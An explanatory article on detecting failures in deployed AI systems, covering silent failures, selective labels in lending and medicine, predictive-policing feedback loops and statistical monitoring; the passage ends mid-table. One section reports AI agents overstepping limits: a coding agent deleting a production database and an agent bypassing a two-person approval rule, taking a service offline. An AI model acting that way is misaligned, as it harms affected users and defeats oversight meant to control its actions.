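# How Failures in Deployed AI Systems Are Detected, and How Feedback Differs Between Chatbots and Decision Systems

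## What counts as a failure, and how it becomes known

Failure detection is how the people who run a deployed AI system, or others with power over it, find out that it has gone wrong. Developers test systems before release, but mostly in controlled settings, and many AI models give different answers to the same input, so some mistakes appear only in real use. How soon anyone learns of them depends heavily on what the system does. A chatbot's user reads each answer as it arrives and can object immediately. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's scoring model sees only a refusal, which looks much the same whether it was right or wrong.

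Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date deployment, the start of real use, from a system's first "at least partial working operation". Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as an event in which the service that a system delivers deviates from correct service. The deviation can arise because the system breaks its specification, or because the specification described the job badly. The second cause matters a good deal for AI, since a hiring model may reproduce a company's past choices exactly as its designers asked and still turn away good candidates. A failure is therefore an output or decision that is wrong, harmful or outside the system's intended purpose, whether or not anyone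 notices.

To call an output wrong, someone needs something to check it against. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines ground truth as "the thing that actually happened", and a label as the answer attached to one example in a dataset. The glossary illustrates the possible mistakes with a model that checks 477 cases for tumours. The model correctly flags 18 tumours and correctly clears 452 cases. It also flags six cases with no tumour, which are false positives, and clears one case that has a tumour, which is a false negative. ("Positive" means only that the system reported finding what it was built to detect.) Counting all four groups requires knowing the truth about all 477 cases, including the 453 that the model cleared. A test set already has those labels, but a clinic that uses the model may never re-examine the patients the model cleared.

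### Crashes and normal-looking mistakes

Some failures can be detected without ground truth. When a program crashes or returns an error code, ordinary monitoring software will alert an engineer. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) calls these failures loud. It calls a failure silent when the system returns the web's standard success code and passes every health check but delivers the wrong content.

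Pandey and Singh found both kinds of failure while stress-testing a gateway, the software that passes requests from an application to several AI providers. When a provider had a brief fault, 100 test agents all retried at the same fixed interval and overloaded it, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The silent failure occurred when two processes served the same conversation. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so whichever wrote second erased the other's addition. The model then answered from an incomplete record, and every request counted as a success. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they happened to be measuring how consistently the model kept to its assigned persona, and the scores dropped under heavy load. They work for a company in this business and catalogue only five failures, so their work cannot show how common silent failures are.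 The distinction between the two kinds does not depend on how common they are, because a check on whether a reply arrived cannot detect that the reply is false.

The term "silent failure" can be misleading. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a failure in which the system delivers nothing at all, and they call a failure that triggers no warning "unsignaled". Most of the hard cases in AI are unsignaled failures.

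### A wrong answer and a wrong refusal

A conversational system is an AI that answers a user directly, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes a misleading answer that Glassman received when she searched Google for the chance of having fraternal twins at different maternal ages. The AI-generated answer gave rates of 5.1% to 6.9% for women over 35 and named a source. Further down the page, another automated answer repeated the numbers from the same website, which at a glance looked like independent confirmation. She found out only by opening the source that the figures covered women who had used assisted reproduction, where transferring several embryos at once is not uncommon. The answer also left out the younger age group, whose rate was even higher.

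Glassman had everything she needed to detect this error herself. She saw the numbers as soon as they appeared, could check the evidence with one click, and could have reported the error within minutes. She still nearly missed it because the numbers, though they struck her as high, agreed with what she already believed and came with a citation.

A consequential decision system is an AI that makes or shapes decisions about people. Suppose a lender in the United States uses one, and it rejects a woman who would have repaid. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gives the lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify her. The lender must disclose the principal reasons but need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, and may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". If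 the lender has her address history wrong, that phrase may be enough for her to suspect the error. If the facts are right but the prediction is wrong, neither she nor the lender can ever discover the mistake from her case alone, because the loan was never made and there is no repayment record to check. She can complain about being refused, but a correctly refused applicant could make the same complaint, so it wouldn't show that the model was wrong.

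Even learning the reason for an automated decision can take years. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises an Austrian case in which a mobile operator denied a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. According to heise online's *ECJ*, the operator gave her no reason beyond the check itself. An Austrian court ruled that the scoring company had broken EU data protection law by withholding meaningful information about the logic involved. Another court that was trying to enforce the ruling then had to ask the Court of Justice what such information must contain. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) goes further for consumer loans by requiring lenders to tell rejected applicants when the assessment was automated and allowing applicants to demand an explanation and a human review. These rights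 help applicants who suspect that a decision was wrong, but they still need grounds for that suspicion.

The two kinds of system overlap. Chatbots and search answers give health advice, and bad advice causes harm away from the screen. Glassman also searched for the daily dose of folate in pregnancy and got two automatically extracted answers that differed tenfold. The larger dose was for pregnancies at higher risk of neural tube defects. The disagreement made her look further. If only the larger figure had appeared, nothing on the page would have prompted her to check.

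AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering, further blur the line between chatbots and decision systems. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 documented incidents involving them. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's production database, and the founder found out only afterwards. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost that service had never dealt with Kiro, so their position was closer to the loan applicant's than to the chatbot user's. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. Whoever deploys the agent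 decides that, so the same model can be closer to a chatbot in one deployment and to a decision system in another.

### Errors on the screen and errors behind it

Much of the difference between the twins answer and the loan refusal is in what the interface shows. Glassman and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. When the filter misses spam (a false negative), the message lands in the inbox, where the user sees and deletes it. When it wrongly removes a real message (a false positive), the user does not know the message exists unless they search the spam folder.

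This imbalance can mislead an operator who learns from users' corrections. Suppose a filter lets through 100 spam messages and hides 100 real ones, and users correct 60 of the visible mistakes but only five of the hidden ones. Judging by the corrections, the filter lets spam through twelve times as often as it hides real mail, though it made 100 mistakes of each kind. The operator would probably respond by making the filter stricter, which would hide more real mail.

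An error tends to stay hidden when the system's output ends the inquiry, so either false positives or false negatives can be the hidden kind. A false positive from the tumour model normally leads to further tests, which can expose the mistake, but a patient with a false negative is sent home. In lending, a borrower who defaults leaves a record, but no record shows that a rejected applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this gap selective labels.

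Errors can go unnoticed in conversational systems too. Glassman and colleagues mention companies that are piloting AI-written case summaries for judges. A judge who reads only the summary cannot notice a detail it omits, however carefully she reads. The researchers point out that an error the user misses does lasting as well as immediate harm, because the user cannot flag it for the system's further training.

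### The detection chain

Before anyone can repair a failure, a person or a monitoring program has to notice the error and report it to someone who can act. The recipient has to distinguish the report from noise, and then somebody has to trace the problem to its cause. The detection lag is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act recognizes it.

Even within a single organisation, a detected failure can go unreported or be traced to the wrong cause. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one AI agent system in commercial use, covers 22 incidents and counts at least 28 occasions on which an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a human in usable form. New cases kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as defences were added. Pandey and Singh describe engineers blaming the network for a garbled message when the fault was in how the gateway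 handled streamed text.

For the early part of the chain, simple arithmetic shows what a count of reports can and cannot reveal:

reports = outputs × error rate × share noticed × share reported

The number of error reports can fall while the number of errors rises. Suppose a system gives 1,000,000 answers a month and 1% of them, or 10,000, are wrong. Users notice half of these errors and report one in 50 of those they notice, so the operator receives 100 reports. The error rate then doubles to 2%, but users notice only 20% of the errors, perhaps because the new mistakes are more plausible or because users have stopped checking. They now notice 4,000 of 20,000 errors, and at the same reporting rate the operator receives 80 reports. The dashboard shows a fifth fewer reports, which looks like an improvement, but the number of unnoticed errors has risen from 5,000 to 16,000.

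The calculation assumes that every report is correct, but people also report good answers that they dislike or misunderstand. If users reported just one in 10,000 of the 990,000 correct answers in the first month, that would add 99 false alarms to the 100 real reports, and someone would have to read all 199 to tell them apart.

Operators rarely know the two shares. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) gives a rough idea of their combined size. The study used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Among the conversations with a failure, 12% contained a visible sign from the user that something was wrong, 79% contained none, and 9% were mixed. The study defined failure so broadly that 63% of all the conversations contained one. Even a plausible answer to a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind counted,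 so many of these failures were probably minor. Some users who gave no sign may also have noticed the mistake and closed the window. But whether or not users notice, an operator who waits for them to object will get few objections. For wrongful loan refusals, the share noticed may be close to zero, in which case there will be almost no reports however high the error rate is.

### What makes one signal better than another

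A feedback signal is any information from use about whether an output was right, such as a rating, an appeal, a repaid loan or a crash. Signals differ in delay. A thumbs-down can arrive within seconds of an answer, while a borrower may take years to default. Signals also differ in coverage, the share of outputs they give any information about. For example, repayment records cover the loans a bank granted but not those it refused.

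Bias is separate from coverage. A signal is biased when the cases it covers differ systematically from the rest. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can check what they get. An operator who relied on complaints would therefore learn much more about bad code than about bad answers in fields where users cannot easily check. A properly checked random sample of 1% of outputs can give a fair estimate of the error rate despite its tiny coverage, while objections from a self-selected 30% of users may not.

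Checking a random sample properly is expensive. Crash logs are nearly free, but re-examining loan files means paying experts. When an applicant was refused, even an expert can judge only whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence, not whether the applicant would have repaid.

The remaining property is independence from the operator, the company that runs the system. Ratings, logs and appeals usually go to the operator, which decides what to keep, count and publish. A journalist's test or a court case does not depend on the operator's willingness to look for failures, but outsiders usually have far less data. A regulator who sees only the complaints that a lender chooses to forward has limited data and still depends on the lender to provide it.

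## Theory: outcomes that a decision system never sees

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for gaps like the one in a lender's repayment records. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. In the paper's bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant would miss a court date only if a judge releases that defendant. Judges try to release the safer defendants, so those with known outcomes are not a random sample. A model that predicts well for them may predict badly for the defendants judges keep in jail.

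### A lending example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. A model approves 600 of them, and 30 of those default. It refuses the other 400, of whom 300 would have repaid.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Refused | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The lender's records show how many approved applicants repaid, but for refused applicants they show only the total. The model was right on 570 of the 600 loans, which looks like 95% accuracy. Over all 1,000 applicants it was right 670 times (570 good loans and 100 justified refusals), so its true accuracy is 67%. Of its 330 errors, the lender sees only the 30 loans that were not repaid.

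More data of the same kind would not help. After a million applications, the lender would know its borrowers' default rate very precisely but still wouldn't know how many of the people it turned away would have repaid. In the example, if the lender assumes nothing about the 400 rejected applicants, anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid. The total number of errors is therefore between 30 and 430, and the error rate is between 3% and 43%.

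The lender's policy may still be sound despite the 300 wrong refusals. The lender cannot tell those 300 people from the 100 who would have defaulted, and if a default costs more than three times what a repaid loan earns, lending to all 400 would lose money. But D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that defaults fall most directly on the lender and wrong refusals on the applicant. The lender therefore has good records of the errors that cost it money but no records of the errors that mainly harm applicants.

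D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers had decided the past applications, and the company wanted to know whether a model could do better. It could tell whether the model would make lending safer by checking repayment records for loans that officers had approved but the model would have refused. But applications the officers had refused had no repayment records, so the company couldn't tell whether the model could safely lend to more people.

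Retraining on new loans does not supply the missing outcomes, and a lender can keep refusing a whole group. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender that repeatedly retrains its model on the loans it has approved. In one simulation, a group made up 15% of the population, but the initial data happened to include no members of the group who had repaid. The first model refused everyone in the group, so none of them entered the training data, and every later model refused them too.

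The lender's own statistics did not reveal the problem. Chien and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance). On the data that the lender could see, the model that shut out the group scored 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 scored by a model that started from representative data. On an unbiased sample of the whole population, the first model scored 0.660 and the second scored 0.756. A one-time change to the approval threshold produced the same pattern. Since the applicants were simulated, these results show that this can happen to a lender, but not how many lenders it has happened to.

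Selective labels can also hide unfair treatment. Equality of opportunity, a common standard of fairness, compares the share of creditworthy applicants that a lender approves in each of two groups. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a lender who calculates these shares from approved applicants alone will always find no difference between the groups, because both shares will be 100% however many creditworthy applicants the lender turned away.

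### Verification bias and apple tasting

Medical researchers studied the same problem decades earlier and called it verification bias. Definitive tests are often invasive, so doctors give them mainly to patients who already look ill. If a clinic followed up only the cases that the tumour model in Google's glossary flagged, it would never learn of the one tumour the model missed, and would conclude that the model had found every tumour.

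Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that selective testing can reverse a model's predictions, which is worse than inflating its score. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and predict which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Only patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, had a label. The data came from an emergency department with 2,437 visits in which the patient had catheterization and 65,854 in which the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test.

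The models did well among catheterized patients, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. For the untested patients, Schubert and colleagues checked the predictions against serious cardiovascular events in the next 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so patients whom the models rated as safer tended to have more events.

The proposed explanation is that some heart disease doesn't show up on an ECG. Doctors catheterize a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. A normal ECG therefore often goes with disease among tested patients, and a model trained on them can learn to treat it as a warning sign. This link doesn't exist among untested patients. Models that learned only the kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG kept AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested.

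The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows the state of the untested patients' arteries, and a serious event can have other causes. But the reversal also appeared when the researchers counted only deaths, and in a simulation where they knew every true outcome.

Learning theorists call the problem one-sided feedback, or apple tasting. According to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the second name comes from a 1992 example by Helmbold and colleagues. A learner in a packaging plant tries to recognise bad apples by sight, but must taste an apple to find out whether it is good. It doesn't taste the apples it rejects, so their quality stays unknown.

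The theory measures how many errors a learner has to make in this situation. For example, a learner might face 10,000 apples of 100 varieties, with 100 apples of each variety and at most one good variety. A learner who tastes one apple of every variety may bite into 100 bad ones. Skipping a variety saves one bite, but if that variety is the good one, the learner wrongly throws away all 100 of its apples. Either way, the learner risks about 100 errors, which is the square root of the number of apples.

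*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) identifies every way the number of unavoidable errors can grow when a learner can choose which apple to consider next, much as a company chooses which applicants to interview. The paper assumes that some rule from a known family sorts the apples perfectly. Depending on how rich that family is, the number of unavoidable errors over *n* decisions stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*, grows roughly with the square root of *n*, or grows in proportion to *n*. The error rate shrinks towards zero in every case except the last.

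These are worst-case results about idealised learners, so they cannot predict a bank's losses. They do show that a lender who never approves a doubtful applicant still makes errors, but cannot count them because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

The outcome is missing for a refused applicant. In other settings, everyone has an outcome, but the prediction has influenced it. Researchers call this effect performativity. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of a high-risk prediction for a disease, which can lead to early treatment that helps the patient avoid the disease.

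A correct warning looks wrong in the records when it leads to treatment that prevents the predicted harm. Suppose a hospital's alarm flags 100 patients, of whom 80 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 50 from deteriorating, so the records show that 30 deteriorated and 70 did not. The alarm's precision, the share of its warnings that came true, appears to be 30%, although 80% of its warnings were correct. The hospital can't tell from these records which 50 patients were saved by treatment and which 20 were never in danger. If a better treatment had saved 70 patients, the recorded precision would have been only 10%.

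Taking such records at face value may make things worse. If the hospital retrained its model on them, the model would learn that patients like these usually stay well and would stop flagging them. Doctors would then stop treating them early, and the 50 would deteriorate. This problem occurs in practice with sepsis alarms, and control charts, which track error rates over time, need to be adjusted for treatment. To recover the true figure of 80%, the hospital would need to know what happened to similar patients whose doctors did not see the alarm.

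A prediction can also look right because people acted on it. Suppose a model predicts that 100 comatose patients will not recover, although ten of them would if kept on life support. Each time doctors follow the model and withdraw life support from one of those ten, its recorded precision rises. If they withdraw it from all 100 patients, all of them die, and the recorded precision is 100% instead of 90%.

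Unseen outcomes can make up more than half of a real dataset. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have regained consciousness, because doctors withdrew life support or a further crisis such as organ failure intervened. The other 1,068 had a usable outcome, and 726 of them recovered. Some earlier researchers counted patients with unknown outcomes as unable to recover. A model trained that way largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment rather than who could have recovered.

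*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions should judge a predictive system as they would any other policy change, by what happens to people when it is in use. For instance, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Because such a trial compares groups of people, it does not need to establish what would have happened to any one of them otherwise, but it also does not show which individual predictions were wrong.

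### The predictive-policing loop

Predictive policing combines selective labels with a system whose decisions shape its future data. Software uses past crime records to decide where officers patrol, the officers record the crimes they find there, and those records go back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this process to a model with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls.

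An urn holds red balls for recorded crime in area A and black balls for recorded crime in area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The chance of finding a crime equals the area's true crime rate, so the officer is unbiased. Even so, each discovery makes another visit to the same area more likely.

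When both areas have the same crime rate, the correct split is half red and half black, but the urn's final split depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour it starts with. If it starts with one red and one black ball, every final split is equally likely, so the model may end up treating A as far more dangerous than B even though their crime rates are the same.

When the rates differ slightly, the outcome is more extreme. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer ends up spending practically all the time in B, although patrols in proportion to crime would give B only about 52%. Starting from an even split, the officer visits each area about 100 times in 200 days and records about ten crimes in A and eleven in B. The urn then holds more balls for B, so the officer visits B more often and records still more crimes there. Whatever the current mix, the odds that a new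 ball is red (for A) are only ten-elevenths of the odds of drawing a red one, so the mix keeps shifting towards B.

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, California, using past police records as the starting balls and estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. They compared the area with the most records, 609 incidents, with a randomly chosen area that had seven. Based on the estimates of drug use, the second area should have received 39% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with none.

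Calls from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a crime wherever the police are. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the formula of Ensign and colleagues implies that giving equal weight to reported and discovered crimes would bring B's share down to about 54%, close to the correct 52%. But the formula assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, and the researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. When they simulated PredPol, a commercial program, its predictions remained prone to the loop even with many reported incidents.

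The proposed remedy is to discard some of the records. If an officer spends 90% of the time in A and 10% in B, the department keeps only 10% of the crimes discovered in A and 90% of those discovered in B. Over 1,000 days the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B, and the department keeps about 9 and 9.9, a ratio of ten to eleven that matches the true crime rates. In the simulations this correction led both the urn and PredPol towards the right allocation, though PredPol's predictions stayed noisy. The correction needs at least occasional patrols in both areas, and it cannot adjust for officers who look harder for crime in one place than in another. The evidence comes only from mathematics and simulation, so it explains how a runaway loop can arise but doesn't measure how strong the effect has been in any police force.

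A lender's decisions can drift in a similar way even if applicants never react to its model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a deliberately simple example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants have one characteristic, the rest have its opposite, and the model is so crude that raising one group's score lowers the other's. If the model initially scores the smaller group slightly higher, the lender approves only that group, they all repay, and retraining on those repayments widens the gap. If the same model were trained on outcomes for all applicants, it would stop favoring the smaller group.

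### Ways to learn about the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is random exploration, which means approving a few people whom the model would refuse. Suppose the lender in the first example picks 20 of its 400 refused applicants at random and lends to them. About 15 will repay and five will default. The estimated repayment rate is then 75%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the true rate among the refused probably lies between 56% and 94%. If that range holds for all 400, the model's error rate is between about 25% and 41%, whereas before the experiment, as far as the lender knew, it could have been as low as 3%.

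To halve the margin of error, the lender would need to make four times as many loans and accept about 20 defaults. If a group like the one in Chien and colleagues' simulation made up 15% of the refused applicants, its members would receive only about three of the original 20 loans, too few to learn much about them. The lender could give that group a higher chance of selection, as long as it records each person's chance and uses those chances to weight the results.

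Exploration needs fewer assumptions than any other remedy, but the cases must be chosen at random. A loan officer who tests only the 20 most promising rejected applicants will overestimate how many of the others would have repaid. The test loans must also carry the ordinary terms, since a higher interest rate could itself cause defaults. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Kilbertus and colleagues that decision-makers who learn from selective labels must act partly at random to avoid making their bias worse. Whether it is ethical to randomize decisions about people's debts or medical tests is a separate question.

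Chien and colleagues also tested an alternative called recourse, in which the lender tells refused applicants what they could change to get approved, then approves them if they make the change. Like exploration, recourse brings refused people into the data. It works best when the change makes repayment more likely, as paying off other debts might. Otherwise applicants may learn to meet the model's criteria without becoming more likely to repay.

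#### Differences between decision-makers

Some institutions already have a source of randomness. In New York City, which judge hears a bail case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this to compare judges with a model that predicted who would fail to appear in court. Their records covered 758,027 people arrested between 2008 and 2013.

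The comparison starts with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released, because their outcomes are known. Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants, and missed court dates fell by 18.7%. If the extra people jailed had been those the model rated riskiest, the same fall would have required jailing only 6.3 percentage points more. The calculation only removes people from a group whose behaviour is on record, so it requires no guesses about people in jail. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction.

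Contraction can test a stricter policy but not a more lenient one. To estimate what would happen if the model made all the release decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the model could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. The assumption could be wrong because a judge may notice something in the courtroom that the data do not contain. The researchers found similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information, but the 24.7% estimate is less certain than the comparison among released defendants.

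The method also depends on decision-makers who differ in how lenient they are. When a lender replaces its loan officers with one model and one threshold, it no longer has a more lenient officer whose loans could show whether applicants the others would reject would repay.

An institution can instead create the differences on purpose, by running a trial in which some officers see the model's advice and others do not. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), whose work D'Amour explains, proved that such a trial reveals the exact difference in errors between the two arms, apart from ordinary sampling error, even though nobody sees the wrong refusals. In an example with 1,000 applicants in each arm, officers without advice approve 600 people, of whom 30 default and 570 repay. Officers with advice approve 650, of whom 40 default and 610 repay. Random assignment means that both arms contain about the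 same number of people who would repay. Officers with advice approve 40 more of them, so they wrongly refuse about 40 fewer. They also make ten more bad loans. Advice therefore reduces total errors by about 30, which can be calculated without knowing how many applicants were creditworthy.

The result requires that a loan's outcome does not depend on whether the officer had advice when granting it, and that the decision on one applicant does not affect another's outcome. It also applies only to decisions that someone carried out. From the data, the lender can calculate only a range for how well the model would do with no officer involved. For example, if a model agrees with the officers on all but 100 of 1,000 applicants, whom it would approve and they refused, its error rate could be anywhere from ten percentage points lower than theirs, if all 100 would repay, to ten points higher, if all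 would default.

#### Expert judgement

Where experiments are impossible, experts can estimate what would have happened. Shen and colleagues' data included 1,429 cardiac-arrest patients whose outcomes were unknowable. Three to five specialists had reviewed each of these patients' files and estimated the chance of recovery with continued life support. Shen and colleagues compared a model trained without these estimates with one trained to match them closely. On patients with known outcomes, the two models had almost identical AUCs, 0.882 and 0.884. On the others, the first model's predictions differed from the average expert estimate by an average of 41 percentage points, and the second model's differed by five.

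A standard check of how well the models ranked patients would therefore have missed a very large disagreement about the patients for whom the prediction mattered most. The expert estimates do not show who was right. Following them made the model's probabilities much less accurate for patients with known outcomes, and the specialists may share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes a version that needs no new reviews. Where experts consistently make the same decision about a type of case, the method adds that decision to the training data as if it were the outcome. This assumes that consistency is a sign of correctness, but experts can also agree because they share a prejudice. Chien and colleagues recall that American lenders once routinely disfavoured applicants from areas near Black neighbourhoods,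 and the lenders' agreement did not show who would have repaid.

#### Filling gaps and setting limits

Statisticians often fill in a missing outcome from similar cases. If an approved and a refused applicant have the same income, debts and credit history on file, the approved applicant's repayment can be used to estimate whether the refused applicant would have repaid. This works only if the file contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. The first condition fails when a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell and the file doesn't record that. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, weighting the tested patients by their ECGs alone did not prevent the upside-down predictions, but weights that included the hidden information did. The second condition can fail even when the files are complete.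 If an automated lender uses a fixed threshold, everyone with the same record gets the same answer, so no refused applicant has an approved counterpart.

Partial identification avoids such assumptions by accepting a range as the answer, like the 3% to 43% in the lending example. A range can be enough to settle a practical question. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) considers a regulator who wants to know whether a system could be more accurate without being less fair. For some systems, the paper shows how to construct an alternative that is more accurate for each of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The proof covers particular measures of accuracy and fairness, and the October 2026 draft contains no application to real data. The work is directly relevant to the EU's AI Act, which requires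 high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, because a figure based only on observed outcomes may overstate a system's accuracy.

A lender can also use such ranges when it retrains. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues train a model on the real outcomes of approved applicants and a worst-case assumption about refused ones, within limits that the lender considers possible. They prove that this model stays within a bounded distance of the one that complete data would produce. The bound is tighter when the limits are narrower. In a lending simulation, the two models performed almost equally well. A lender that knows nothing about the people it refuses has to set the limits at 0% and 100%, and needs outcomes from similar applicants to justify narrower ones.

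## Theory: how many cases it takes to notice a change

Even an operator who eventually learns the right answer in every case cannot detect a change in the error rate immediately. Errors arrive irregularly, so a week with many errors may be due to chance, and the operator needs more labeled cases to tell whether the rate has changed. The number needed depends on how rare errors are and how much their rate has changed.

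### Showing that failures are rare

Suppose an operator checks *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

A hundred cases without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3%. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, an operator needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure turns up among the 30,000, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the operator needs about 47,000 cases in total, with no second failure, to bring it back below 1 in 10,000. These figures assume that the checkers catch every failure. If they miss half, the upper limit after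 *n* cases with no detected failure doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance prefers it to counting spontaneous reports when a side effect emerges only after a drug goes on sale. Because 3/*n* is an upper limit, treating it as the actual frequency can make a side effect look more common than it is.

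### Noticing that errors have doubled

Now suppose a system's error rate rises from 1% to 2%. The operator wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and catches a real doubling 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of labelled cases is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 790

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the distances, in standard deviations, that cut off 5% and 20% of a bell curve. The square roots measure how much the outcome of a single case varies at each error rate.

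The counts make the result easier to see. At the old rate, 800 cases contain eight errors on average, and the operator sounds the alarm at 13 or more. At the new rate they contain 16 on average, and the count reaches 13 about 80% of the time. (The bell curve is only an approximation for such small counts. The exact chance of a false alarm is about 6%.)

Large changes take far fewer cases to notice than small ones. Noticing a jump in the error rate from 1% to 5% takes about 75 cases, while noticing a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 63,000. This matters when a system gets worse for only some people. If errors double for a group that makes up a tenth of all cases, the overall rate rises only to 1.1%. An operator who tracks that group separately needs 800 cases from it, or about 8,000 cases in all, instead of 63,000. But somebody has to think of the group beforehand, and tracking more groups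 raises the chance of a false alarm.

Collecting 800 labels takes much longer for some systems than for others. A chatbot operator who labels 10,000 answers a day has them in about two hours. A hospital that labels 20 cases a day needs 40 days. A lender that also gets 20 labels a day, each a year after the loan, needs about 405 days, and its labels cover only the loans it granted.

A team can shorten the wait by tracking an earlier outcome that tends to correlate with the final one. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) suggest that a hospital with a model for 30-day survival could also monitor how well it predicts five-day survival. A lender could similarly watch for missed first payments. The early outcome can mislead if its link with the later one changes, but they think a false alarm does little enough harm to make the approach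 worthwhile.

### The CUSUM chart

The 800-case test has an awkward feature: the operator has to wait for a batch to fill, and a change halfway through gets diluted by the good cases before it. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by updating a running total after every case. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control, and hospitals now use it to monitor surgery. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the update rule as

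*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

Here *C*ₜ is the total after case *t*, and *W*ₜ is a weight that depends on whether the case was an error. The weight is the logarithm of the result's probability at the bad rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. With a normal rate of 1% and a bad rate of 2%, an error adds log(0.02/0.01) = 0.69, and a correct case adds log(0.98/0.99) = −0.01. When the total passes a control limit, the chart signals an alarm.

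Suppose the limit is 3 and the first 30 cases are correct. The total stays at zero, because the rule does not let it go negative. (Otherwise a long good spell would build up credit that hid a later decline.) Then errors start to arrive:

| Case with an error | Correct cases since the last error | Total just before | Total just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 30 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 52 | 20 | 0.49 | 1.18 |
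| 83 | 30 | 0.88 | 1.57 |
| 94 | 10 | 1.47 | 2.16 |
| 110 | 15 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
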